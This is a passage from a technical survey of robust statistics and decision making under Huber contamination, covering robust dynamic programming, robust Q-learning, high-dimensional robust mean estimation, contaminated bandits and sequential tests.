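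Huber chose his neighborhoods to obtain procedures that work well under small errors in the model, and he judged a neighborhood by the resulting procedure. He did not claim that the neighborhoods represented beliefs. If 5% and 6% contamination lead to almost the same estimator, it doesn't matter much to him which is right, whereas for Walley they are different beliefs with different betting prices. Dilation likewise matters to someone who reads the interval as a belief, since she then knows less than before, but it does not affect a test or estimator that the statistician fixed in advance.

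Hampel's 2001 theory falls between these positions. He uses lower and upper probabilities to express what someone has learned, but ordinary probabilities to make decisions. He also judges bets by their average result over all the data that might have occurred. A bettor may therefore lose on average after some observations, as long as she does not lose when her results are averaged over all possible data, whatever the true parameter.

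If an experiment has succeeded in its only trial and nothing was known in advance about its chance of success, the probability of another success could still be anything from 0 to 1 under the generalized Bayes rule. Hampel's preferred bet gives another success a lower probability of about 0.66, or 0 if the first trial had failed. When a decision is required, he uses a probability of ¾ that the first result will repeat. Averaging over possible data protects Huber's test from the notch, and here it lets a person learn from complete ignorance. But Hampel's bets need not be favorable after every particular observation, so he gives up Walley's coherence.

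## Planning with contaminated transition probabilities (2003 onward)

In Huber's robust statistics, the contaminant is a source of bad data. The statistician wants to estimate the center of the good observations or decide which of two nominal models is right, and the bad observations interfere with that. In the early 2000s, economists and engineers developed a general theory of planning long sequences of decisions with sets of probabilities. When researchers later applied Huber's neighborhood to such planning, the contaminant became part of the world in which the decisions would take effect.

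### Corrupted data and a changed world

Suppose an insurer has records of 100 contracts, of which 99 earned her 1 each and one lost 200. The average is −1.01, but the median, which limits the influence of rare observations, is 1. If a clerk typed the loss by mistake, the median is the better guide, and she should keep selling. If the loss was real, relying on the median is dangerous, because she will lose money by selling more contracts.

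Now suppose the records are clean and show no losses, but up to 1% of future contracts may lose as much as 200. The lowest expected gain per contract is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−200), which is again −1.01. A robust planner starts with the gain of 1 and prepares for −1.01, whereas a robust statistician tries to recover the gain of 1 from contaminated data.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the difference to timing. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the decision whose worst expected loss over a set of distributions is smallest. It protects against a change after the decision, so the data come from one distribution and the loss depends on another, possibly worse one. In robust statistics the corruption comes before the decision, so the data come from the contaminated distribution but the loss depends on the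 clean one. The forecaster in the first section, who announced 0.37 for an event with nominal probability 0.30, was already in the planner's position, because her loss depended on outcomes from the contaminated distribution.

Blanchet and colleagues conclude that a robust statistician can be optimistic, because the contamination has already happened when the estimate is chosen and the data contain traces of the clean distribution. They suggest choosing the estimate and a cleaned-up version of the data together to minimize the loss. In one example they cite, the statistician may reweight the squared deviations (xᵢ − T)², as long as the reciprocals of the n weights add up to n². The best weight for an observation is inversely proportional to its distance from T. The minimized loss is then the square of the average distance, which is smallest when T is the median.

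Huber's own theory was less optimistic than this account suggests. He fixed the estimator first and then assumed the worst contaminant for it, as in distributionally robust optimization. The firmer distinction between his theory and distributionally robust optimization is which distribution determines the loss. This is easy to miss because the two share vocabulary. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that deal with outliers in data.

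### Robust dynamic programming

The standard model for planning is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state s, and the planner chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and looks for the policy with the largest expected total discounted reward.

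Let V(s) be this largest total when the process starts in s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)],

which says that the best total consists of a reward now and the best discounted total from the next state on. One can solve it by starting with any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. This method is called dynamic programming.

The transition probabilities usually come from data, and small errors in them can make the computed policy perform badly. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, responded by giving each state and action a set of possible transition distributions. Both works led to journal articles in 2005. J. K. Satia and R. L. Lave had already planned with sets of transition probabilities in 1973, but Iyengar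 points out that such earlier methods needed far more computing than ordinary dynamic programming. The value of a policy is now its smallest expected total over all the ways in which nature can choose from these sets. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where p ranges over the set for s and a.

This equation is correct if the sets are rectangular, which means that nature may choose a distribution separately at each state and action. Iyengar describes this as a kind of independence, because nature's choice now does not limit its choices later. One can therefore find a plan's worst case by finding the worst case from the next step onward and then choosing the worst distribution for the current step. Shapiro (2014) defines rectangularity by this decomposition into steps. Iyengar also showed that under rectangularity the planner needs neither randomization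 nor memory of earlier states.

Nilim and El Ghaoui considered two models of how nature chooses the transition probabilities. In the first, nature chooses them once and keeps them. In the second, it may change them at every step. They found the first model easier to justify statistically but apparently hard to solve over a finite number of steps, so they solved the second, which gives a bound on the planner's loss in the first. With discounting, the gap between the two vanishes as the number of steps grows. It also makes no difference whether the planner or nature moves first, or whether they take turns. Sets based on relative entropy require little extra computation.

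### What goes wrong without rectangularity

Suppose a sailor crosses two lakes, each with a prize of 1. She wins the first prize with probability λ and the second with probability 1 − λ, because the wind that helps her on one lake hinders her on the other. She knows only that λ is the same for both lakes and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Her expected winnings are 1 for every λ. The robust Bellman equation, without discounting, uses the worst λ for each lake separately, 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, and gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A planner who relies on it would accept a certain payment of 0.8 instead of the trip.

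The set in this example is not rectangular, and treating it as rectangular makes the trip look much worse than it can be. Finding the exact worst case requires analyzing both lakes together. In a longer problem, the sailor would also learn something about λ from early results, so her best policy might depend on the whole history so far. Iyengar warns that rectangularity is not always appropriate, especially when the process never ends. He considers its effects less serious if the planner uses only stationary policies, which choose the same action whenever the process returns to a state.

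Nature may also have to choose before it sees the action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) states that, with a separate set for each state and action, nature sees the action first. Under a weaker condition called s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state but not for each action. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that the discounted problem is still tractable under this condition, though the best policy may have to be random. For example, a planner looking for a prize behind one of two doors gets nothing if nature hides it after seeing her pick, but if nature has to hide it first, she can toss a coin and win half the time.

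### Rectangular sets and consistent plans

Iyengar took rectangularity from economics. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2002; journal version 2003), Epstein and Schneider asked when a person who judges options by the worst case over a set of priors will stick to her plans. They called her dynamically consistent if she prefers one plan to another now whenever she is sure to prefer it after the next piece of news. The buyer who approved of a ticket on the first coin, then refused it whatever the second coin showed, violated this condition.

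One of their examples uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The probability of blue can be anything from 1/6 to 1/2. One ticket pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is red or green, and another pays 1 if it is blue or green. The lowest expected payment is 0.50 for the first ticket and 0.67 for the second, so the decision maker prefers the second. She then learns whether the ball is green. If it is, both tickets pay. If it isn't, the probability of red is at least 0.40 and the probability of blue at least 0.33, so she now prefers the first ticket.

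Epstein and Schneider proved that if her preferences at every stage satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, suitably adapted, she is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates every prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if combining the probabilities of the next piece of news from one prior with the probabilities of what follows each possible piece of news from others always gives a prior in the set. The set for the urn is not rectangular. In the smallest rectangular set that contains it, the probability of red ranges from 0.20 to 0.56, although she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. With this larger set she prefers the first ticket from the start, at 0.50 against 0.44. This makes her choices consistent, but she gives up a ticket that she knows has a two-in-three chance of winning.

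Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases, and find it more natural when people form beliefs about one step at a time. They also distinguish the probability laws that a person considers possible from the set that represents her preferences. The second set may be larger because it also reflects her reasoning backward from the end, so it is not a pure state of belief in Walley's sense.

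Whether a contamination neighborhood is rectangular depends on what one contaminates. In the previous section, a single contaminant affected the joint distribution of a series of coin tosses, and after ten tosses the radius for the remaining ones had grown from 0.10 to 0.99. That neighborhood is not rectangular, and the smallest rectangular set around it would be close to complete ignorance about the later tosses. Contaminating each step separately with the same radius gives a rectangular set. Huber's 1965 test already allowed for this kind of contamination.

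Contaminating every step is a much stronger assumption than contaminating the whole path once. With a radius of 0.01 per step, the contaminant has a 63% chance of determining at least one of 100 transitions.

### The contaminated Bellman equation

For planning, each transition distribution P(·|s, a) has its own ε-contamination neighborhood, and nature does the most harm by putting the whole contaminant on the worst state. The robust Bellman equation is therefore

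V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ((1 − ε) Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′) + ε min V)],

where min V is the value of the worst state in the whole process. This state is the same wherever the planner is and whatever she does, so the last term, γε min V, is one constant for all states and actions. It has no effect on which action is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation for the nominal model with the discount factor γ(1 − ε) instead of γ. The robust optimal policy is therefore the policy that an ordinary, less patient planner would choose.

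The values themselves are also easy to recover. Let U(s) be the optimal value in the nominal model with discount γ(1 − ε). A constant c added to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). Setting c = γε min V and solving for min V gives

V(s) = U(s) + γε min U/(1 − γ).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, the contamination level ε is 0.01, and the worst state is worth 0 because it pays nothing and the planner can never leave it. She can receive either 1 at every step, starting now, or a single payment of 60 now. Under the nominal model, the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so she should choose it. With contamination, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and the stream is worth 1/0.0199, or about 50, so she should take the 60. If the nominal model is right, she gives up 40 in expected value by taking the 60.

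How much contamination matters depends on how far ahead she looks:

| Value of 1 per step | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 | 9.2 |
| γ = 0.90 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 |

The contamination radius has a small effect on the value of a plan only if it is small compared with 1 − γ. When ε rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the minimax variance of Huber's estimator rises from 1.07 to 1.26, but the value of the patient planner's stream falls by two thirds. The planner is more sensitive because a bad transition can eliminate all later rewards and can occur at any step, whereas a bad observation has a limited effect on Huber's estimate.

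Rectangularity does not make the worst case any worse in this model. The worst contaminant always puts all its mass on the same state, so the worst case would be the same if one fixed contaminant had to apply to every state and action. The sailor's problem was different because the worst λ on one lake was the best on the other.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) states as a proposition that the contamination model is equivalent to ordinary planning with a smaller discount factor, and treats this as a sign that the model has limited applicability. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the equivalence for processes with a fail state, whose value is 0, and concludes, more favorably, that a planner can gain robustness by looking less far ahead. Both conclusions are reasonable. The equivalence gives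 a planner a reason to discount more heavily and lets her use any ordinary planning program. But it also means that this kind of robustness can only make her less patient, and can't make her avoid one action because its consequences are less certain than another's.

### When the equivalence fails

The argument holds only if the radius is the same everywhere. Suppose two actions bring the same reward now and, under the nominal model, both lead to a state worth 50. A planner who has tested the first action more thoroughly might give it a radius of 0.01 and the second a radius of 0.05. With γ = 0.99 and a worst state worth 0, the discounted future is worth 49.0 after the first action and 47.0 after the second. She should therefore prefer the first, whereas a planner using only the nominal model would be indifferent at any discount factor.

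*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a test in which a robot that collects empty cans can either search for one or wait. The uncertainty concerns only the result of searching. When the robot's battery is low, the robust policies have it wait, while the ordinary policy has it search. The ordinary policy earned more reward when the test conditions were close to those in training, and the robust policies earned more when the conditions differed greatly.

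The contaminant must also be free to send the system to any state. This is often unrealistic, as a walk along a cliff illustrates. Reaching the goal is worth 100, and falling is worth 0. The path along the edge takes 5 steps and the inland path takes 8. Let γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. If a slip on the inland path only costs the walker a step, the comparison is:

| | Edge, 5 steps | Inland, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
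| Nominal model | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Contaminant can send her anywhere | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Contaminant limited to local slips | 90.4 | 92.2 |

If the contaminant is unrestricted, the walker may end up at the bottom of the cliff from anywhere, including the inland path, so she gains nothing by keeping away from the edge and should hurry along it. Only a restricted contaminant gives her a reason to walk inland. But restricting it sensibly requires knowing which accidents are possible where, and Huber designed his neighborhood for people who lack that knowledge.

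Other neighborhoods behave differently even when the radius is the same throughout. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 50, another leads to states worth 100 and 0 with equal probability, and no state is worth less than 0. With 10% contamination, the worst-case expected value of the next state is 45 for both actions. In a total variation neighborhood of the same radius, the worst case moves 0.1 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst state. The first action still gives 45, but the second gives 0.4 × 100 = 40.

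The equivalence holds for the best policy among all policies, but not for comparisons between two fixed policies. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) describes the extra term as independent of the policy, which is true within one step of the recursion, where V is already given. But over the full recursion the term depends on the value in the policy's worst state, which can differ between two fixed policies. Suppose that with the shorter discount one policy is worth 50 at the start and −10 in its worst state, and another is worth 48 at the start and −2 in its worst state. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, their robust values at the start are 40.1 and 46.0, so the second is better. This reversal cannot affect the choice among all policies, because the optimal policy has the highest value in every state, including the worst.

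The conflict can arise when the planner must satisfy a constraint, such as keeping the expected total of a second quantity above a threshold. A fail state removes the conflict, because the lowest value is then 0 under every policy. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* warns that the planner should still use the original discount factor to set the threshold and test the policy. She uses the smaller one only to protect against errors in the model, not because she cares less about the future.

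### Learning a robust policy

So far the planner has known the nominal model, but in reinforcement learning she has to learn a policy from observed transitions. The standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. After each observed transition from s to s′, it moves this estimate a little toward r(s, a) + γ max_b Q(s′, b), where b ranges over the actions available in s′.

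Wang and Zou's *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) considers a learner who practices in a simulator, or in an environment similar to the one where she will use the policy. It takes the contamination neighborhood from Huber's 1965 paper, calling the radius R instead of ε, and changes the target of Q-learning to

r(s, a) + γ[(1 − ε) maxᵦ Q(s′, b) + ε minₓ maxᵦ Q(x, b)],

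where x ranges over all states. The last term is the learner's current estimate of min V, so she does not need a model of the transition probabilities. Wang and Zou proved that the method converges as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor, and uses the same amount of memory. They also gave a method for problems with too many states for a table.

They assume that the training data are clean and that the contamination is in the environment where the learner will use the policy. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024), by contrast, an adversary falsifies some of the recorded rewards, which is Huber's original problem.

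*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the approach to methods that adjust a policy directly. It recommends the contamination set because it suits systems exposed to random disturbances, attacks and outliers, and because it keeps the analysis tractable. The set is simple because the worst-case contamination depends on a single number, min V. For the same reason, the robust problem has the same optimal policy as an ordinary problem with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − ε), so a learner who wants only that policy could run ordinary Q-learning with this discount. This makes it less surprising that robust Q-learning converges about as fast as the ordinary method.

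*Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a transformer encoder, a type of neural network, to speed up robust Q-learning under this model. It estimates the nominal transition probabilities from the data as they arrive but assumes a known radius that is the same everywhere. It justifies the robust method on the grounds that the policy from ordinary Q-learning can perform much worse when the true transition probabilities differ from the nominal ones. That is a fair criticism of Q-learning with the original discount γ, but a comparison with Q-learning at γ(1 − ε) would be more informative. Q-learning with that discount has the same optimal policy as the robust method, so the comparison would show whether the additional machinery helps the learner find that policy sooner.

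## Learning from contaminated feedback (2016 onward)

Unlike the robust planners of the previous section, a learner may face Huber's original problem of contaminated data. For example, a sensor may fail occasionally, or someone may falsify a fraction of the ratings in an online shop. Huber's estimator of location is not enough for such cases, because modern data often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates and a learner who acts also determines which data she sees.

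### Estimating a center in many dimensions

Suppose each good observation has d independent normal coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the statistician wants to estimate their center. A fraction ε of the observations comes from an arbitrary contaminant. The obvious method is to take the median of each coordinate separately. In one dimension, no estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median, whose bias is at most 0.066 at ε = 0.05. But a contaminant with a huge value in every coordinate shifts all d medians by 0.066, which puts the estimate 0.066√d away from the center. That distance is 0.66 for 100 coordinates and 6.6 for 10,000. At a distance of 6.6, a normal distribution centered at the estimate hardly overlaps with the true one, although the contamination changed no probability by more than 0.05.

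Tukey proposed a better median in 1975. Draw a flat boundary through a candidate point and count the share of observations on each side. The depth of the point is the smallest share that any such boundary leaves on one side, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. In a very large sample the true center has a depth of at least (1 − ε)/2, because every boundary through it leaves half of the good observations on each side. A point at distance b from the center has a depth of at most (1 − ε)Φ(−b) + ε, even if all the contamination lies on its far side. The deepest point must therefore satisfy

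(1 − ε)Φ(−b) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2.

At ε = 0.05 this gives b ≤ 0.132, whatever the number of coordinates.

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved the corresponding result for finite samples. With n observations and ε below 1/5, the squared error of Tukey's median is at most of order

max(d/n, ε²),

and no estimator has a better order in the worst case. The coordinatewise median achieves only d·max(1/n, ε²). With 10,000 observations of 100 coordinates, and ignoring constants, Tukey's median can tolerate about 1,000 outliers before they do more harm than ordinary sampling error. The coordinatewise median can tolerate about 100.

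The fastest known algorithms for Tukey's median take time exponential in d. Chen, Gao and Ren extended the idea of depth to covariance matrices and obtained the same rate, but they considered their estimator practical only up to about ten dimensions. They called it urgent to find out whether a fast algorithm could reach these rates.

Simpler methods bring back the factor √d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the observations, is quick to compute, but its error can also be of order ε√d. Discarding distant observations doesn't help enough either. With 100 coordinates, a typical good observation lies about 10 from the center, since its squared distance is a sum of 100 squares that average 1. An adversary can therefore move the mean by 0.5 by putting 5% of the data at a single point 10 from the center, where the distance is not unusual.

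### The filtering algorithm

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave a fast method whose error does not grow with the dimension. Suppose the corrupted observations shift the mean by Δ in some direction. Because they make up only a fraction ε of the data, they must lie Δ/ε from the center on average in that direction. Their squared distances then average at least Δ²/ε², which raises the variance in that direction by about Δ²/ε. In the example above, the cluster raises the variance from 1 to 5.7, so the corruption is visible in the covariance matrix even though no single observation looks strange.

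The algorithm uses this as follows:

1. Discard observations that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of what remains, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1.
3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), report the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each observation lies from the mean along this direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are several times more observations than normal data could supply, and discard everything beyond it.
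5. Go back to step 2.

Most of the observations beyond the cutoff must be corrupted, so each pass removes more bad data than good, and the process stops while good data remain. At that point Δ²/ε is at most of order ε log(1/ε), so the error of the mean is at most of order ε√log(1/ε). The logarithm appears because the adversary in this analysis is stronger than Huber's contaminant. He sees the whole sample and may delete good observations as well as add bad ones. He can lower the variance by about ε log(1/ε) by deleting good observations from the tails, and so hide an equal increase from the bad ones.

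In the example, a cutoff at 5 removes the whole cluster and almost no good observations. If the adversary puts the cluster only 2 from the center, the variance rises to just 1.14 and the filter may not remove it, but then the mean moves by only 0.1.

The method needs a sample of order d/ε², up to logarithmic factors. It requires knowing more about the good data than the median does, because it treats any excess variance as a sign of corruption. If the good data vary more in one direction and the statistician does not know this, the filter will cut them. Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave a version for normal data with an unknown covariance matrix, which needs a sample of order d²/ε². They say that *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) later extended the approach to much weaker assumptions about the good data and tested it on real and synthetic data.

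By 2026 many such algorithms existed. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes polynomial-time and even nearly linear-time estimators whose error from corruption does not depend on the dimension and comes close to the theoretical limit for broad classes of distributions. But a multivariate trimmed mean with the optimal rate for heavy-tailed data still has no known polynomial-time implementation. Testing is less developed than estimation. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) notes that the finite-sample theory of robust tests for a mean remains largely confined to models close to the normal model.

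Not knowing ε is a bigger problem for confidence statements than for estimates. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that one can run the algorithm for a range of ε values and choose among the results by a series of comparisons, losing little accuracy. But the statistician still can't say how accurate the chosen estimate is, because the data give only a lower bound on ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of high-dimensional confidence sets when ε is unknown.

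Fast algorithms do not remove the bias that contamination causes. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic". Natural restrictions on the contaminant can improve results, but according to the review, little is known about such restrictions in high dimensions.

### Arms that no amount of data can tell apart

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner picks one of k actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. She sees a reward drawn from the distribution of the arm she picked and learns nothing about the others. If μ\* is the largest mean reward of any arm and μₜ is the mean of the arm she picks in round t, her regret is

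Tμ\* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T).

With clean data, regret can grow much more slowly than T, because she can try every arm until she knows which is best.

Now suppose that in each round, with probability ε, an arbitrary value replaces the reward she sees, while her regret still counts the clean means. If rewards are 0 or 1, the total variation distance between two arms with clean means p < q is q − p. By Huber's 1965 condition for overlapping neighborhoods, the arms can therefore produce identical data if

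q − p ≤ ε/(1 − ε).

Allowing other rewards between 0 and 1 does not raise the limit, because the means of two distributions on that range differ by at most their total variation distance.

At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.11, so means of 0.5 and 0.6 are too close to tell apart. If the false rewards are always 1 on the worse arm and 1 a tenth of the time on the better arm, both arms show a 1 in 55% of rounds. A learner who settles on the worse arm loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Exploring for longer doesn't help, because she would see the same data if the arms were swapped. Each arm is the worse one in one of these two cases, so any rule has an expected regret of at least 500 in one of them.

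### Finding the best arm

In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) studied how many pulls it takes to identify the best arm with high probability, rather than regret. They allow unbounded rewards, so they define the best arm by the median of its uncontaminated rewards instead of the mean. The mean can mislead even when rewards are bounded. In their example, a survey of academic salaries between zero and a million dollars, the mean can move by about $100,000 if 10% of the answers are false. The median moves much less because most salaries are close to it.

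Contamination can shift the apparent median of arm i by some amount Uᵢ, which is Huber's maximum bias of the median if the rewards are normal. If Δᵢ is the gap between the best median and that of arm i, the learner has only the effective gap

Δᵢ − (U_best + Uᵢ)

to work with. If this is zero or negative, she can't be sure of finding the better arm. If it is positive, the number of pulls she needs is roughly proportional to one over its square, and Altschuler and colleagues proved that no algorithm does much better. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.05, each U is 0.066, which gives:

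| Gap between medians | Effective gap | Pulls needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.3 times |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.8 times |
| 0.20 | 0.07 | 8.7 times |
| 0.13 | none | no number is enough |

Their algorithm replaces the mean in an old algorithm with the median. It pulls every remaining arm once per round and drops any arm whose estimated median trails the leader's by more than an allowance, which shrinks as the random error shrinks. If every effective gap is positive, contamination alone cannot put a worse arm ahead of the best one, so the best arm survives with high probability.

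Several algorithms that are faster on clean data do not extend to contaminated data. They may drop the best arm if a nearly equal one remains, because on clean data the small losses from these replacements add up to a small total. With contamination, each replacement adds a further uncertainty U, which does not shrink with more data.

Altschuler and colleagues also considered stronger adversaries. An adversary who knows all past and future clean rewards does no more harm than one who fixes the contaminants in advance. One who can also target particular values, such as the highest rewards, makes the problem harder by at most a factor of about two. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) returns to the mean as the target, which makes sense only if the clean rewards are limited in some way.

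### Contextual bandits

Often the learner has some information before she acts, such as a patient's test results before she chooses a treatment. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, studied this problem, called a contextual bandit, with losses instead of rewards. In each round every action comes with a list of features, and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. With probability ε, an adversary replaces the loss that the learner sees. For any fixed ε below one half, their algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps the regret in clean losses to at most order

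σε√(K log(1/ε)) · T,

plus terms that grow more slowly than T. Here K is the number of actions and σ measures the ordinary noise in the losses.

Regret still grows in proportion to T, as one would expect from the two indistinguishable arms. Earlier bounds for contaminated contextual bandits contained a factor of R, the largest expected loss that the features can produce. The new bound removes R from the leading term, which is an improvement because R can be far larger than σ. In controlling a robotic arm, for example, some actions may need orders of magnitude more torque than others, even though the result of each action is fairly certain.

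Huber's clipping cannot achieve this. Suppose σ = 1 and there is a single feature, which equals −1 in a fraction of about ε/R of the rounds and 1/R in the rest. The adversary can corrupt the common rounds to bias the fitted loss there by about ε, as in the location problem. The fitted weight is then wrong by about εR, and so is the predicted loss in the rare rounds. With ε = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the error is about 100 noise standard deviations, ignoring constants. The rare rounds contain the information needed to correct the weight, but clipping limits their influence as it does that of outliers. Chen, Koehler and colleagues proved that every method that minimizes a convex loss can fail in this way, including Huber's and least absolute deviations.

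Their own method alternates between fitting the feature weights by least squares and giving less importance to the observations that fit badly. In the second step, the retained observations must preserve about a fraction 1 − ε of the features' spread in every direction, which prevents the method from discarding the rare but informative rounds. Discarding only the corrupted rounds would meet this condition, because corruption occurs at random and so affects all directions alike. The method chooses the fit and the cleaned data together, which is the optimistic approach that Blanchet and colleagues associate with robust statistics. Above ε = 1/3, the alternation can settle on a rule that fits the corrupted data, so a more elaborate optimization has to replace it.

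The method makes no assumption about how the features are distributed, and an adversary may even choose them each round in response to the learner's earlier actions. But the method does require that the corrupted rounds be random and that corruption leave the features intact. If only a fraction ε of the rounds have a nonzero feature and the adversary can choose which rounds to corrupt, it can corrupt exactly those and reverse the sign of the weight undetectably. The guarantee also assumes that losses are close to linear in the features and that the ordinary noise has light tails.

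### Regret against a guaranteed value

In robust planning, by contrast, the learner actually receives the contaminated rewards. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of learning for this situation. A model M assigns a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes to each action a, which amounts to a credal set per action. In each round, nature may pick any member of M(a), and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.

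The guaranteed value of an action is its smallest expected reward over M(a), and the value of the model is the largest guaranteed value of any action. The learner starts with a class of models and does not know which of them are correct. Her regret against a correct model is

T × (value of the model) − (expected total reward she receives),

for the worst behavior of nature that the model allows.

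This changes the conclusion about the two arms with ε = 0.1. One model gives the first arm a nominal mean of 0.5 and the second 0.6, and the other model swaps these means. The guaranteed values are 0.45 and 0.54, so each model has a value of 0.54, from its better arm. If both arms give a reward of 1 in 55% of the rounds, both models are correct, and the learner receives about 5,500 over 10,000 rounds whichever arm she picks. She has no regret, because the models guarantee only 5,400. If the false rewards were only errors in her records, however, she might still be losing 1,000 without knowing it.

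Most learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true distribution is among the learner's candidates. Appel and Kosoy consider this unrealistic for a machine in the physical world, because an exact description of its surroundings would be far too large for it to use. They need only a model whose sets contain the truth. A household robot's model could give fixed probabilities for the movement of objects and a set of probabilities for the behavior of people. A model can also consist of a single constraint, such as that one action yields at least 0.7 on average. Several models may be correct at once, and a learner with low regret against all of them does, on average, nearly as well as the best guarantee among them, or better.

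Her algorithm predicts the outcome of each action, picks an action at random, and then drops models that have disagreed too much with the predictions. It measures disagreement as the distance from the prediction to the nearest member of M(a), which is zero whenever the prediction lies inside the set. It chooses the probabilities of the actions to keep regret low under models that nearly agree with the prediction. Regret under other models can be higher for a while, because the outcomes help her rule them out. Appel and Kosoy call the regret she cannot avoid in this compromise the decision-estimation coefficient, a concept adapted from the theory for ordinary models. If the coefficient shrinks like some power of the allowed disagreement, and good predictions are possible, total regret grows more slowly than T. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can keep regret below order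 T^q for any q < 1.

The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is correct and the market's prediction lies outside the model's set. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever. With 1,000 models, this ensures that the expected squared distances to a correct model add up to less than about 12, with probability 99%, however many rounds there are.

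Another bettor profits if the market overestimates the reward. Without this bettor, the market could stay too optimistic. For example, if a correct model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an arm that actually yields 0.8, the market could keep predicting 0.9 without ever contradicting the model.

For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. However, the new bound grows faster with the number of states. Unlike the robust Q-learner of the previous section, this learner trains on the contaminated process itself, and the sets can have any convex shape. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm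 can reach order √T.

The theory still requires at least one model in the class to be correct in every round, whatever has happened before. Larger sets make this more likely but lower the guaranteed reward, and a model that allows every distribution is always correct but guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Somebody must therefore still choose the size of the sets, as Huber's statistician had to choose ε. The learner must also observe outcomes accurately enough to compute her true reward. Finally, a correct model's sets stay the same from round to round, so a mistake in one episode cannot lower the value the model guarantees in later ones. This excludes a robot that can permanently break itself, but allows damage that lasts only until the end of the episode.

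## Sequential tests and more than two hypotheses (2020 onward)

Deciding when to stop collecting data is itself an action, even if it is the only one a learner can take. A statistician testing a hypothesis can look at each observation as it arrives and either announce a result or collect another. Wald worked out the theory of such tests in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁/p₀ as the data come in. It accepts P₁ when the product reaches an upper threshold, accepts P₀ when it falls to a lower one, and otherwise continues. Fauß and colleagues restate Wald's main result in their survey. With the right thresholds, the test meets the required error probabilities exactly and uses the fewest observations on average under both hypotheses.

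A sequential test can need far fewer observations than a test with a fixed sample size. With P₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and P₁ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), outcome 3 multiplies the product by 6 and outcome 1 divides it by 6. Suppose the statistician stops when the product reaches 36 or 1/36, which happens as soon as one of these outcomes has occurred two more times than the other. Each error then has probability 1/37, or 2.7%, and she needs 3.8 observations on average. A test with a fixed sample size needs 8 for the same error probability.

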